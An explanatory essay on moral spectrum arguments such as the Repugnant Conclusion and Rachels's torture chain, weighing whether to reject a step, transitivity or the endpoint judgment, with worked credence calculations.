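# When a Chain of Plausible Moral Steps Ends in a Conclusion We Reject: Revising a Step or the Conclusion

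## How small plausible steps lead to a conclusion most people reject

A spectrum argument, or continuum argument, moves from a first option to a very different last one through many small steps, each of which looks like an improvement. If every step really is an improvement, the last option should be better than the first. In the cases that interest moral philosophers, most people judge that the last option is not better. The best-known case comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how good their lives are. Philosophers have built similar arguments about pain, depression, political freedom and the length of a single life.

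### A chain of 24 steps

In one imagined world, ten billion people all live at welfare 100, where welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. On the scale in Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), zero is the point at which it makes no difference to someone whether they continue in that state or cease to exist. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below it are worse than nothing. A life at 100 is wonderful, and a life at 4 is barely worth living because its good only just outweighs its bad.

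Each step in the chain lowers the level of welfare by 4 and triples the number of people. The starting population is P0, the next is P1, and so on to P24.

| Population | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 10 billion | 100 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| P1 | 30 billion | 96 | 2.9 × 10^12 |
| P2 | 90 billion | 92 | 8.3 × 10^12 |
| P12 | 5.3 × 10^15 | 52 | 2.8 × 10^17 |
| P23 | 9.4 × 10^20 | 8 | 7.5 × 10^21 |
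| P24 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4 | 1.1 × 10^22 |

The populations in this chain are alternatives, not stages in one history, so no one loses 4 units of welfare at any step. Each step only compares how good two whole populations would be, supposing that they do not differ in justice, freedom or anything else that might matter apart from welfare.

### Why each step looks like an improvement

A step judgment is the judgment that one option in the chain is better than the option just before it. Lives in P1, for example, are 4 percent less good than lives in P0 but still superb, and there are 20 billion more of them. It seems odd to insist that so small a loss of quality matters more than all those extra lives.

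In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) states the general premise behind the steps, which is that for any population at one level of welfare, some much larger population at a slightly lower level would be better. One can deny this by holding that a slight loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers. P0 would then be better than a trillion trillion people at welfare 99, and Parfit agrees with the writers who find this view very implausible.

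Total welfare also rises at every step, nearly tripling at the first and growing by half at the last. A person can accept the step judgments without thinking that only total welfare counts, but they need to believe that an extra life worth living makes the world better in some way. Anyone who is neutral about whether additional happy people exist has no reason to prefer P1 to P0.

The evidence on how many people share that belief is more mixed than philosophers tend to assume. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which members of the public saw the creation of new happy people as good. But it also reports an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 46 percent of respondents judged a larger population with excellent lives better than a smaller population with equally excellent lives. For merely good lives, the figure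 was 35 percent. If fewer than half prefer more people when quality stays the same, a step that also lowers quality can hardly be obvious to everyone. However, some respondents' comments show that they were worrying about overpopulation, which people are meant to set aside when judging the chain.

The steps also differ in proportional size. Four units is 4 percent of 100 but half of 8, so someone might find the first step obvious and the last one doubtful. The problem remains even if every step cuts welfare by the same proportion. At 4 percent per step, the chain takes 79 steps to get from 100 to just under 4, while the original takes 24 to reach 4.

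### Why the last population seems worse

Transitivity is the principle that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. Since P1 is better than P0 and P2 is better than P1, P2 is better than P0. P3 is better than P2, so P3 is also better than P0. Applying the principle 23 times leads to the conclusion that P24, a vast population in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living, is better than P0, a population of ten billion people with wonderful lives.

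That result is an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. The endpoint judgment is the direct judgment that the last option is not better than the first. People who make this judgment about P24 usually mean that no number of such lives would be enough, not just that 2.8 × 10^21 is too few.

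How strongly one feels this depends on how one imagines a life at welfare 4. Parfit distinguishes several versions. The people might live for a single happy day, which would be too short to be good but would still contain some of the best things in life. They might have full lives in which great goods barely outweigh great evils. Or their lives might be drab, with nothing bad in them and very little good. To picture this clearly, he suggests imagining beings psychologically much simpler than us. He mainly discusses the drab version, and he finds the conclusion much less repugnant in the single-day version.

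Writers on this problem often say that most people reject the conclusion, usually without giving figures. Temkin (2014) says so too in *Rethinking the Good*, but his figures are for a parallel case about pain. He has asked thousands of people in lecture audiences two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. The second is which of two very long lives would be better. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture that the person later forgets, and the other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over 95 percent choose the shorter, slightly sharper pain in the first case, and that over 95 percent choose the extra mosquito bite in the second. Yet a series of changes, each to a slightly sharper but shorter pain, leads from the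 extra monthly bite to the torture. By the majority's first answer, each change is an improvement, so by transitivity the torture is better than the extra bite.

These are a lecturer's estimates from shows of hands, but they suggest that the same people readily make both kinds of judgment. Kraut's *Rethinking the Good*, a review of Temkin's 2012 book of that title, explains how. When two options are close in quality, numbers seem to determine which is better, but they seem to stop mattering when the options are very far apart in quality. Someone can think in both ways for a lifetime without trouble, because ordinary choices rarely form a chain from one end of the range of quality to the other.

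The public may reject the Repugnant Conclusion less firmly than philosophers do. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants cared about both the total and the average welfare of a population, and their preference for the better total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

### Parfit and the origin of the conclusion

Earlier philosophers had come close to the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) cites Henry Sidgwick, who observed that utilitarian principles favour population growth beyond the point at which average happiness is greatest. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit later named the conclusion and made it a central problem.

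Parfit came to this conclusion from a puzzle about future people. Suppose a woman has an illness that would give any child she conceived now a permanent handicap, but she will recover in a few months. It seems she should wait. Yet if she waits, she will have a different child, so waiting isn't better for the child she would otherwise have had. A natural reply is that it doesn't matter which child is born, only how good the resulting lives are. One simple way to generalize this reply is what Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls the Impersonal Total Principle: other things equal, the best outcome is the one with the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living.

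This principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion because it allows enough additional lives to make up for any loss in the quality of lives, just as the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. Parfit wrote that he found the conclusion "very hard to accept" and took this as a strong reason to resist the principle.

Giving up the principle was not enough to avoid the conclusion, because Parfit also found a way to reach it by steps that don't assume that only total welfare matters. He starts with a population A and adds a second group of people whose lives are worth living but less good, and whose existence affects nobody in A. He then compares the result with a population B, which is the same size as the two groups combined. Everyone in B is equally well off, below the level of A but above the average of the two groups. If the addition makes things better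 and B is better still, B is better than A. The same reasoning leads from B to C and, as Parfit puts it, "on down the Alphabet" to Z, where everyone's life is barely worth living.

He wanted a theory, which he called Theory X, that would give the right answer about the woman and her child and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He did not find one in 1984. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report that formal arguments have since proved it impossible to avoid the conclusion without rejecting some other principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, point out that the difficulty arises for any moral theory, utilitarian or not, on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

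### Twenty-six claims that cannot all be true

With the numbers fixed, one can write the conflict out in full:

1. P1 is better than P0, P2 is better than P1, and so on up to P24 and P23. (These are 24 separate step judgments.)
2. "Better than" is transitive.
3. P24 is not better than P0.

That makes 26 claims, which form an inconsistent set, meaning they cannot all be true. Any 25 of them can be true together, so rejecting any one removes the contradiction. Philosophers have defended rejecting quite different ones.

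- Huemer accepts the endpoint. He argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is true and that the intuition against it is mistaken.
- Parfit, in 2016, rejects the steps. He denies that the larger population is better than its neighbour, on the ground that the two are too unlike for any precise comparison of their value.
- Stuart Rachels rejects transitivity. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, quotes a chain that Rachels offers as a counterexample to it, which runs from one year of excruciating agony to 10^50 years of mild pain.
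- Temkin suspends judgment. He argued for many years that spectrum arguments refute transitivity, and now thinks that those claims were too strong. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who has to drop one but "can't decide which one".

Someone in Temkin's position who suspends judgment still has to believe that at least one of the 26 claims is false, even without saying which. Someone who rejects a step can also reject others. For example, a person who ranks populations by average welfare rejects all 24 step judgments, because the average falls at every step.

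### Why validity does not decide the matter

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The argument that P24 is better than P0, based on the 24 step judgments and transitivity, is valid. One therefore cannot consistently accept all the premises and deny the conclusion, but someone who has accepted the premises can still give one up. A person who is sure that P24 is not better than P0 can infer that at least one premise is false.

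The inconsistent set yields 26 valid arguments, one against each member. Transitivity, the endpoint judgment and the first 23 step judgments together imply that P24 is not better than P23. All the step judgments and the endpoint judgment together imply that transitivity fails. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer any of these arguments to the others. Parfit made this point about his own paradox in 1984, arguing that nobody can dismiss one of several inconsistent claims merely because it conflicts with the rest, since the same is true of each of them.

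Many philosophers use "intuition" to mean the impression that a claim is true, which a person has before reasoning their way to it. The endpoint judgment rests on an intuition, but so does the judgment that P1 is better than P0 and, to a large extent, so does transitivity. The conflict is therefore not between an argument and a gut feeling. Huemer treats all such intuitions as evidence that can mislead but is good until something defeats it.

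We can distinguish the 26 claims by how much confidence each deserves. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim their credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1. A person might have a credence of 0.99 in transitivity and 0.8 in some step judgment, and the argument's validity does not determine either number. Huemer accepts that it is sometimes rational to reject a premise simply because the conclusion is very implausible, and that we can know that things move without being able to answer Zeno's arguments against motion. Parfit (2016) uses a similar test, by which an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He judges that the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion fails this test, while Huemer thinks we should instead give up the intuition against the conclusion.

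## First check: whether the steps really lead to the conclusion

Before giving up a moral judgment, one should check that the argument requires doing so. A spectrum argument might never reach its last option, might use "better" in different senses, or might rely on transitivity where it does not hold. In each case, a person could consistently keep every step judgment and the endpoint judgment.

### A chain that never arrives

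Suppose welfare after n steps is 50 + 50/2^n. It starts at 100, and each step halves its distance from 50 and triples the number of people.

| Step | Welfare of each person | People | Sum of everyone's welfare above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 billion | 5.0 × 10^11 |
| 1 | 75 | 30 billion | 7.5 × 10^11 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 90 billion | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 3 | 56.25 | 270 billion | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 50.05 | 5.9 × 10^14 | 2.9 × 10^13 |

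Each of these steps can be an improvement. Someone who values populations by the sum in the last column will accept every step judgment, because that sum grows by half at each step, however long the chain continues. Welfare in the chain always stays above 50, so they can also accept transitivity and still deny, without contradiction, that any population at welfare 4 is better than the first one.

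John Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that several well-known spectrum arguments wrongly assume that a sequence of ever smaller quantities must eventually reach any given lower level, when it may approach a limit above that level. His main example is Parfit's 2016 argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Its steps rest on a general premise, which Broome calls Substitution, that some larger population at a slightly lower level of welfare is always better. The premise does not specify how much lower, so the steps may shrink.

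Broome explains the point with a graph that has the number of people on the horizontal axis and their welfare on the vertical axis. He picks a very good population and draws the boundary of the region containing every better population. If extra people can make up for lower welfare, the boundary slopes downwards to the right. But it can flatten and approach a horizontal line without reaching it. If that line lies above the level of a life barely worth living, no number of such lives would be better than the very good population, and Substitution can still be true.

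It is odd to count only welfare above 50, since lives at 49 would then make the world worse. Broome's argument does not depend on any such special level, because the asymptote is specific to one starting population, and a less good starting population may have a lower one. It also does not assume that some populations are impossible to rank precisely, the assumption Parfit used to try to escape the conclusion.

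### What would repair the argument

The argument becomes valid with a stronger premise, which Broome calls Sequential Substitution. This is the premise that some finite sequence of populations starts with the very good one, gets better at every step, and ends at the level of lives barely worth living. Together with transitivity, it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The Repugnant Conclusion also implies the premise, so the two are equivalent given transitivity. If some vast population at the lowest level is better than the very good one, those two populations form such a sequence.

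The two premises are easy to confuse. Substitution says that for every population, there is some drop in welfare that extra people could make up for, but the size of that drop may vary from one population to another. To get a finite chain, we need a single size of drop that extra people could make up for in every population. Broome compares this with one of Zeno's paradoxes. At every point in its flight, an arrow still has some small distance to go. It doesn't follow that there is one small distance that it always has left. If there were, the arrow would never land.

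Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, had already made this kind of objection to a chain about pain that Rachels and Temkin used. Carlson replied that the flaw is merely technical and can be repaired by giving the drop in intensity a fixed size. He finds the resulting premise just as plausible as the weaker one. He also doubts that people can distinguish infinitely many intensities of pain, and if they cannot, a chain of noticeable decreases must eventually reach the lowest intensity.

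Broome accepts that Parfit's argument would be valid if welfare came in smallest units. But he thinks Substitution might then be false for populations far larger than any that could exist, so this would make no difference to ethics.

The 24-step chain is valid, because its drops are all the same size and take it down to 4. The version with drops of 4 percent also gets there, because its levels approach zero and so pass below 4. However, Substitution alone does not support either version. It implies only that extra people can make up for some drop from 52, and that drop might be much smaller than 4.

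Suppose the asymptote for P0 lies at 50. P12 is at 52 and P13 is at 48, so P13 cannot be better than P0, however many people it contains. The thirteenth step is therefore not an improvement if the first 12 are.

Broome thinks that Sequential Substitution should lose its appeal once we see this. He argues that we cannot expect intuition to distinguish two claims that differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". He adds that most non-philosophers would probably reject even Substitution, because they are neutral about adding people. For example, economists who assess a road safety project count the lives it saves, but never the children the survivors later have.

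The point about word order is a convincing criticism of the general premise but a weaker objection to a particular step. Someone can judge that P13 is better than P12 without making a claim about every population. The possibility of an asymptote shows only that this judgment could be false, and a person who finds all 24 judgments compelling still has a valid argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

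You can tell a chain has failed this check when its author cannot say how far each step goes or how many steps there are, and relies on "and so on" to reach the end.

### Whether "better" means the same thing throughout

Outcome A might be better than B in total welfare, B better than C in human achievement, and C better than A in justice. Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, uses a case like this to show that a ranking that looks circular may not be. Transitivity applies to "better all things considered", and seemingly to "better with respect to justice", but not when the comparisons mix different senses of "better".

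He gives a similar example about chess. Bobby regularly beats Boris, Boris regularly beats Garry, and Garry regularly beats Bobby. Bobby is rated 2780, Boris 2700 and Garry 2850. Garry is the best player even though he regularly loses to Boris, the worst of the three, because being a better player depends on results against all sorts of opponents.

Such shifts are easy to miss in ordinary speech. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, discuss a six-dollar coffee that is expensive and a seven-dollar sandwich that is not. Both descriptions can be true, though they sound contradictory, because "expensive" means expensive for a coffee in the first case and expensive for a sandwich in the second.

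One can test a moral argument for this by adding "all things considered" to every step. The argument fails if a step that seemed true when the reader had only one respect in mind no longer seems true when everything counts. The 24-step chain does well on this test because its populations differ only in size and welfare.

A subtler shift remains. People judge by numbers when they compare close neighbours in a chain, but not when they compare its two ends. Temkin doesn't regard this as a confusion. He contrasts two views of what makes outcomes good. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We could in principle give each outcome a score, and since "has a higher score than" is transitive, "better than" would be too. On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what we compare the outcome with,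 so an outcome might have one value compared with its neighbour and another compared with something distant. If this view is right, transitivity can fail even if "better" means "better all things considered" in every comparison.

### Rachels, Temkin and the torture chain

Transitivity would fail if every comparison in some finite chain were true, including the one between its ends, and "better" meant the same thing throughout. Rachels and Temkin think they have found such chains.

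In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) gives a version of Rachels's chain that starts with a life containing one year of excruciating agony. The next life contains two years of slightly less intense pain, and the one after that contains four years of pain slightly less intense than that. After 25 doublings, the pain lasts 2^25 years (about 33.6 million) and is no worse than a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite. The lives are all equally long and are neutral apart from the pain, perhaps because the person is unconscious for the rest of the time.

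Each option seems worse than the one before, since a slight reduction in intensity hardly makes up for twice the duration. Yet the last option seems better than the first. If all these judgments are correct, "better than" can form a cycle.

Pummer reports that Rachels and Temkin think giving up transitivity is the best way to stay consistent, because they find the step judgments so plausible and the claim that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture so implausible. Temkin uses his Essentially Comparative View to explain how transitivity could fail.

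Temkin acknowledges how much would have to change if we gave up transitivity. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, takes it as an axiom. People also rely on it without noticing. Someone choosing between seven cars might compare two, discard the worse one, compare the winner with the next car, and so on, finding the best in six comparisons. This makes sense only if a car worse than the discarded one can't be better than the car that beat it.

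### The reply that transitivity belongs to the meaning of "better"

Pummer describes an earlier argument of Broome's with two premises. The first is that "better than" means "more good than". The second is that every relation of the form "more F than" is transitive, because of what "more than" means. It follows that "better than" is transitive.

Pummer finds neither premise clearly compelling. He challenges the second with an example from Temkin in which one thing is "larger" than another if it is taller or heavier. A could then be larger than B because it is taller, B larger than C because it is heavier, and C larger than A because it is taller.

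Dorr and colleagues respond to examples of this type by agreeing that people could use "more westerly" in a deviant way, so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul more westerly than Tokyo. But they deny that this is a genuine comparative, because its meaning does not come from combining "westerly" with the ordinary meaning of "more".

Their evidence for transitivity comes from how we use comparatives. If someone says that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but that the soup isn't better than the dessert, they seem to contradict themselves. This isn't specific to goodness. If we're told that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

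Still, a definition cannot settle the matter. Pummer points out that if one outcome is better than another, then, other things equal, there is more reason to bring it about. If transitivity were true only because of how we had decided to use "better", that decision would help determine whether we have more reason to bring about torture or a vast period of hangnail pain, and it clearly can't do that. Temkin similarly replies that others may define "better" so that transitivity holds, but he is talking about which outcome there is most reason to rank as more desirable.

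Dorr and colleagues think that Rachels and Temkin understand their own words very well but are mistaken about a substantive question of logic. They do not claim that transitivity is true by definition. On this modest reading, the linguistic evidence is a good reason to be highly confident in transitivity, but not certain of it.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leads a person to pay for something they could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean in 1955 has three contracts on his desk:

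- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige makes up for the slightly lower pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She holds A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less.

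A candidate who knows the offers in advance can avoid this. She sees that if she accepted the second trade and got B, she would then pay to exchange it for A, ending up with A and $60 poorer. She would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so she stops after the first trade.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a series of offers that also catches people who look ahead. With the dean's prices, the candidate again starts with A, and the dean first offers to end the matter if she pays $20 to keep it. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B at no charge. If she refuses that too, he offers to exchange A for C.

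She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and paying $20 to keep A. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays for a contract she could have kept by refusing every offer.

The same method works on circles of any length, including Rachels's. Imagine a person who faces the year of agony and can exchange it for any of the other 25 options, offered in order. They would take the 33.6 million years of mild pain if it were the only offer left. But at each earlier offer, they would prefer the current option to the next one. Reasoning backwards, they expect to end up with two years of slightly milder agony unless they pay to keep the one year, so they pay. If a one-cent difference in price also never changes their preferences, they can lose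 more than a million dollars in a longer series.

So far this is an argument about preferences, and a defender of Rachels could say that it is irrational to have circular preferences even if the options really are better than each other in a circle. Huemer's version, which Pummer sets out, closes this gap:

1. If "better than" is not transitive, there could be options that form a circle, each better than the next by more than a trivial amount.
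2. It is rational to choose the better of two options, even at a small cost, whatever one has chosen before.
3. So each trade in the money pump would be rational, whatever one has chosen before.
4. If it is rational to do one thing, and rational to do another whether or not one has done the first, it is rational to do both.
5. So the whole series of trades would be rational.
6. The whole series is not rational.
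7. So "better than" is transitive.

Huemer expected Temkin to reject the second claim. One could argue that a person who has already paid twice has a reason to refuse the third trade, even though it offers something better. But this fits badly with Temkin's own account of "better" as what there is most reason to rank higher, since the person would still have to rank what the third trade offers higher. The money pump makes transitivity harder to deny, though it doesn't quite rule out denying it.

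### Nebel's argument from good and bad

Nebel avoids questions about trading and does not assume transitivity. He uses two simpler principles, that anything worse than something bad is also bad and that anything better than something good is also good.

He begins by adding three years of ecstasy to every option in Rachels's chain. The amount is meant to make the first option neutral, so that the ecstasy exactly balances the year of agony, and readers who disagree can adjust it. The argument then runs as follows:

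1. Each option still seems worse than the one before, since the ecstasy is the same in all of them.
2. The fourth option has eight years of pain only a little milder than the agony, so it is bad overall.
3. Every later option is worse than a bad one, so the last option is bad too.
4. The first option seems worse than the last, so it is also bad.
5. But the first option is neutral.

Someone who makes Rachels's judgments therefore has to call a neutral life bad. Nebel then varies the pleasure as well. The first option in his combined chain has one year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step the pain becomes slightly milder and lasts twice as long, while the pleasure becomes slightly more intense and lasts half as long. The last option has three years of ecstasy and 33.6 million years of mild pain.

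Each option seems much worse than the one before. People who share Rachels's judgments should also think that the last is good and that the first is bad, because no amount of mild pleasure makes up for the agony. But if the first is bad and each later option is worse than the one before, the last must be bad.

One way out is to deny that whatever is worse than something bad must itself be bad. Temkin has defended a similar claim about hair. If a hairy head gains many hairs at each step but its hair becomes slightly less evenly spread, it seems to get hairier, yet it may end up with a bald spot six inches across and not count as hairy. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because whatever makes one head hairier than another should also count towards its being hairy. He adds that nobody could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and still not want the second.

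The other way out is to say that nothing is simply good or bad, just as nobody is tall except by comparison with some group. Nebel answers that the problem returns once we specify a comparison. Suppose we call a life good if creating a person who would live it would be better than creating nobody. Some of the lives still seem good by this standard and others bad, but the step judgments still imply that if the first life is bad, they all are.

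Nebel admits that he has no decisive argument for his two principles, but giving them up seems harder than giving up one comparison between two long and complicated lives, which is enough to break the circle. He therefore keeps transitivity and concludes that at least one comparison in Rachels's chain is mistaken, but he isn't certain whether it is one of the 25 small ones or the one between the first and last lives.

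## Comparing confidence in the steps with confidence in the rejection

We assume for now that transitivity is certain, so either the endpoint judgment about the 24-step chain or at least one of the step judgments is false. To decide which to revise, a person can ask how confident they are in each. Probability theory limits which levels of confidence are consistent with each other.

### How much doubt the steps must contain

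A valid argument can have premises that are each very likely and a conclusion that is certainly false. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the premises "ticket 1 won't win", "ticket 2 won't win" and so on are each very likely, but the conclusion "no ticket will win" is false. Edgington (1995) uses this case in *The Logic of Uncertainty* to introduce a limit on how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be. A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false, and the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

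If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and it equals that sum only if no two of them can happen together.

Suppose you are 90 percent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80 percent sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Your doubts add up to 30 percent, so you must be at least 70 percent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Edgington notes that this limit doesn't apply to predictions about who will beat whom in a tennis tournament, because beating someone, unlike getting a higher mark, is not transitive.

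The 24-step chain concludes that P24 is better than P0. A person's credence that this conclusion is false can be no higher than the sum of their doubts about the steps. Someone who is 97 percent sure of each step can therefore be at most 72 percent sure that the conclusion is false (24 × 0.03 = 0.72). They cannot consistently be 90 percent sure that it is false, although none of these credences looks unreasonable by itself.

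The gap is small when spread over 24 steps. To be 90 percent sure that the conclusion is false, a person needs an average doubt of 3.75 percent per step, so being 96.25 percent sure of each could be enough. The doubts need not be equal. Doubts of 1 percent about each of the first 20 steps and 18 percent about each of the last four add up to 92 percent. Someone who easily accepts the drop from 100 to 96 but hesitates over the drop from 8 to 4 might have doubts like these.

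However, the limit of 0.72 is reachable only if no two steps can be false together. If the doubts are independent, so that learning that one step is false would not change one's confidence in the others, the probability that at least one is false is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 percent. If the steps must be either all true or all false, it is 3 percent. A person who is 97 percent confident in each step can therefore be at most 72, 52 or 3 percent sure that the conclusion is false, depending on how the doubts are related.

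### How to restore consistency

The limit shows that something has to change, but not what. One way to find out is to start with the person's original credences and remove the impossible combination. Let s be their original credence that all the steps hold, and z their original credence in the conclusion. If they treat these two questions as independent, there are four possibilities.

| Steps | Conclusion | Starting probability |
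|---|---|---|
| All hold | True | sz |
| All hold | False | s(1 − z) |
| At least one fails | True | (1 − s)z |
| At least one fails | False | (1 − s)(1 − z) |

The possibility in the second row cannot occur, because the argument is valid. Removing it leaves a total probability of 1 − s(1 − z), and dividing the other three by this total makes them add up to 1 again. The new credence in the conclusion is

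z / (1 − s(1 − z)).

Suppose someone starts out 90 percent sure that the conclusion is false, so z = 0.1. If the 24 steps are independent and the person has a credence of 0.97 in each, then s = 0.97^24, or about 0.48. The formula gives 0.1 / 0.567, so their credence in the conclusion rises from 10 to about 18 percent. Their confidence in each step falls only from 97 to about 95 percent. They can still reject the conclusion and think each step is very probably right.

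Now suppose that all the steps hold if and only if one principle is true, and that the person is 97 percent sure of that principle. Then s is 0.97, and the formula gives 0.1 / 0.127, so credence in the conclusion rises from 10 percent to about 79 percent. The person should now think the conclusion is probably true, although their credence in the principle falls to about 76 percent.

The results differ because ruling out the impossible case removes a fraction s of the probability that the conclusion is false and none of the probability that it is true. Before the rescaling, the rejection loses about half its probability with independent steps and 97 percent with one principle.

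Most people's doubts probably lie between these extremes. The middle row of the next table assumes a 2 percent chance that a shared principle is false, in which case all the steps fail. It also assumes that the remaining doubts about the steps are independent of one another.

| Doubts about the steps | All steps hold, at first | Conclusion, afterwards | Each step, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 18% | 95% |
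| Partly shared | 77% | 32% | 90% |
| All from one principle | 97% | 79% | 76% |

### Why dependence matters more than the number of steps

A longer argument deserves less trust if the errors in its steps are independent, because each step then adds a chance of error. But lengthening the chain from 24 to 79 independent steps, each still held with 97 percent confidence, lowers the final credence in the conclusion only from 18 to 11 percent. Making the 24 steps depend on one principle raises it from 18 to 79 percent, and adding more steps that depend on that principle then makes no difference.

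Which case real spectrum arguments resemble depends on why a step might be false. Suppose you learned that moving from welfare 52 to welfare 48 is not an improvement, even with three times as many people. If you would then doubt the other steps much more, your doubts are largely shared. If you would instead trust the other steps more, because you had found the one bad step, your doubts mostly exclude each other.

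Both reactions make sense. Neutrality about adding happy people and ranking populations by average welfare each undermine every step, so a person who takes either view seriously has one reason to doubt all the steps. A doubt based on Broome's asymptote may apply only to the steps where welfare drops below it.

Someone might be 90 percent sure that exactly one of the 24 steps crosses such a boundary, think each step equally likely to be the one, and have no other doubts about the steps. They would then be 96.25 percent sure of each step and 90 percent sure that the conclusion is false. These credences are consistent, so the argument gives them no reason to change anything. Similarly, someone can know that one lottery ticket will win while expecting each particular ticket to lose.

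People seem to accept the step from 52 to 48 for much the same reason as the step from 100 to 96, namely that the loss is small and many more people exist. This supports the shared model, but a common reason for accepting the steps does not guarantee that they all hold. Being 97 percent sure of the principle behind them means being 97 percent sure that it has no exception anywhere in the chain. Being 97 percent sure of each step separately is not enough to justify that confidence, because it is consistent with any credence from 28 to 97 percent that all the steps hold.

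To reach the 79 percent result, a defender of the Repugnant Conclusion therefore needs a separate argument for the principle. The view that only total welfare matters would provide one, since it supports every step. But that view also directly implies the conclusion, so someone who was nearly certain of the view would not start out 90 percent sure that the conclusion was false.

Real spectrum arguments seem to me­rit neither extreme: their support is too similar for the independent model, but their steps could fail separately.

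### Which assumptions are doubtful

The calculation treats transitivity as certain, though few people should be certain of it after reading Rachels and Temkin. We can relax this assumption by counting transitivity as another premise. A credence of 95 percent in it adds 0.05 to the total doubt, which raises the limit from 0.72 to 0.77. This hardly affects the independent case, where the final credence in the conclusion falls from 18 to 17 percent. But in the one-principle case it falls from 79 to about 59 percent, because there was so little other doubt.

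The steps and the conclusion also probably don't start out independent, since anyone drawn to total welfare will find both more plausible. This matters little, because whatever the starting relation between them, confidence in the conclusion ends up between 16 and 19 percent in the independent-steps case and between 77 and 100 percent in the one-principle case.

The starting numbers matter much more. If the person in the one-principle case had started out 99 percent sure that the conclusion was false, instead of 90 percent, their final confidence in the conclusion would have been 25 percent instead of 79. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 97 or 99 percent sure of a moral claim. Edgington regards exact credences as a useful idealization and warns that interesting results should not depend on small numerical differences. By that standard, the large effect of shared support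 is a reliable result, but the exact figures of 79 and 25 percent are not.

A deeper problem is that there is more than one consistent way to revise these credences. Probability theory normally assumes that people already know all the logical relations between claims, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would never have started with these credences. Removing the impossible case is a natural repair, but in the one-principle case, a person could also keep their 90 percent confidence that the conclusion is false and lower their credence in the principle to 10 percent.

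The repair follows conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, which keeps the ratios between the surviving possibilities fixed. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that a different rule is preferable when people learn that something is true and, in doing so, change their views about how it is true. This could easily happen to someone who discovers the conflict. They learn that either a step or the rejection is wrong, but if they discovered the conflict by noticing that they had only tested the principle on similar populations, they also have a reason to think that the principle is the mistake. In *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, Eva and Hartmann (2018) also propose methods for learning from arguments that go beyond standard conditionalization.

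### Believing each step without believing them all

In the independent case, the person ends up 95 percent sure of each step but only about 8 percent sure that all 24 hold. Authors are often in a similar position, confident in each claim they make but doubtful that all of them are true.

In the preface paradox (Makinson 1965), a writer believes every statement in their book but sincerely admits in the preface that it contains errors. Makinson presents this as an everyday case in which it is rational to hold beliefs that logically cannot all be true.

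The paradox arises because it seems that someone who believes two claims should also believe that both are true. Edgington replies that this is roughly right for two claims but not when we apply it repeatedly, because each claim adds some uncertainty. If a book contains 1,000 independent statements and its author is 99.9 percent sure of each, they should be about 63 percent sure that at least one is false. The conclusion must depend on many premises, as Adams and Levine note of the similar lottery case. With only two premises, a person who was 90 percent sure that the conclusion was false would have to be, on average, at least 45 percent sure that each premise was false.

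Someone who, like Temkin, cannot decide which claim to give up can instead become slightly less confident in every step. But they should be careful about acting on their judgments about the steps. It may be reasonable to choose P13 over P12 if that is the only choice they will ever face. If they chose this way at all 24 steps, they would end up with P24, which they think is probably no better than P0.

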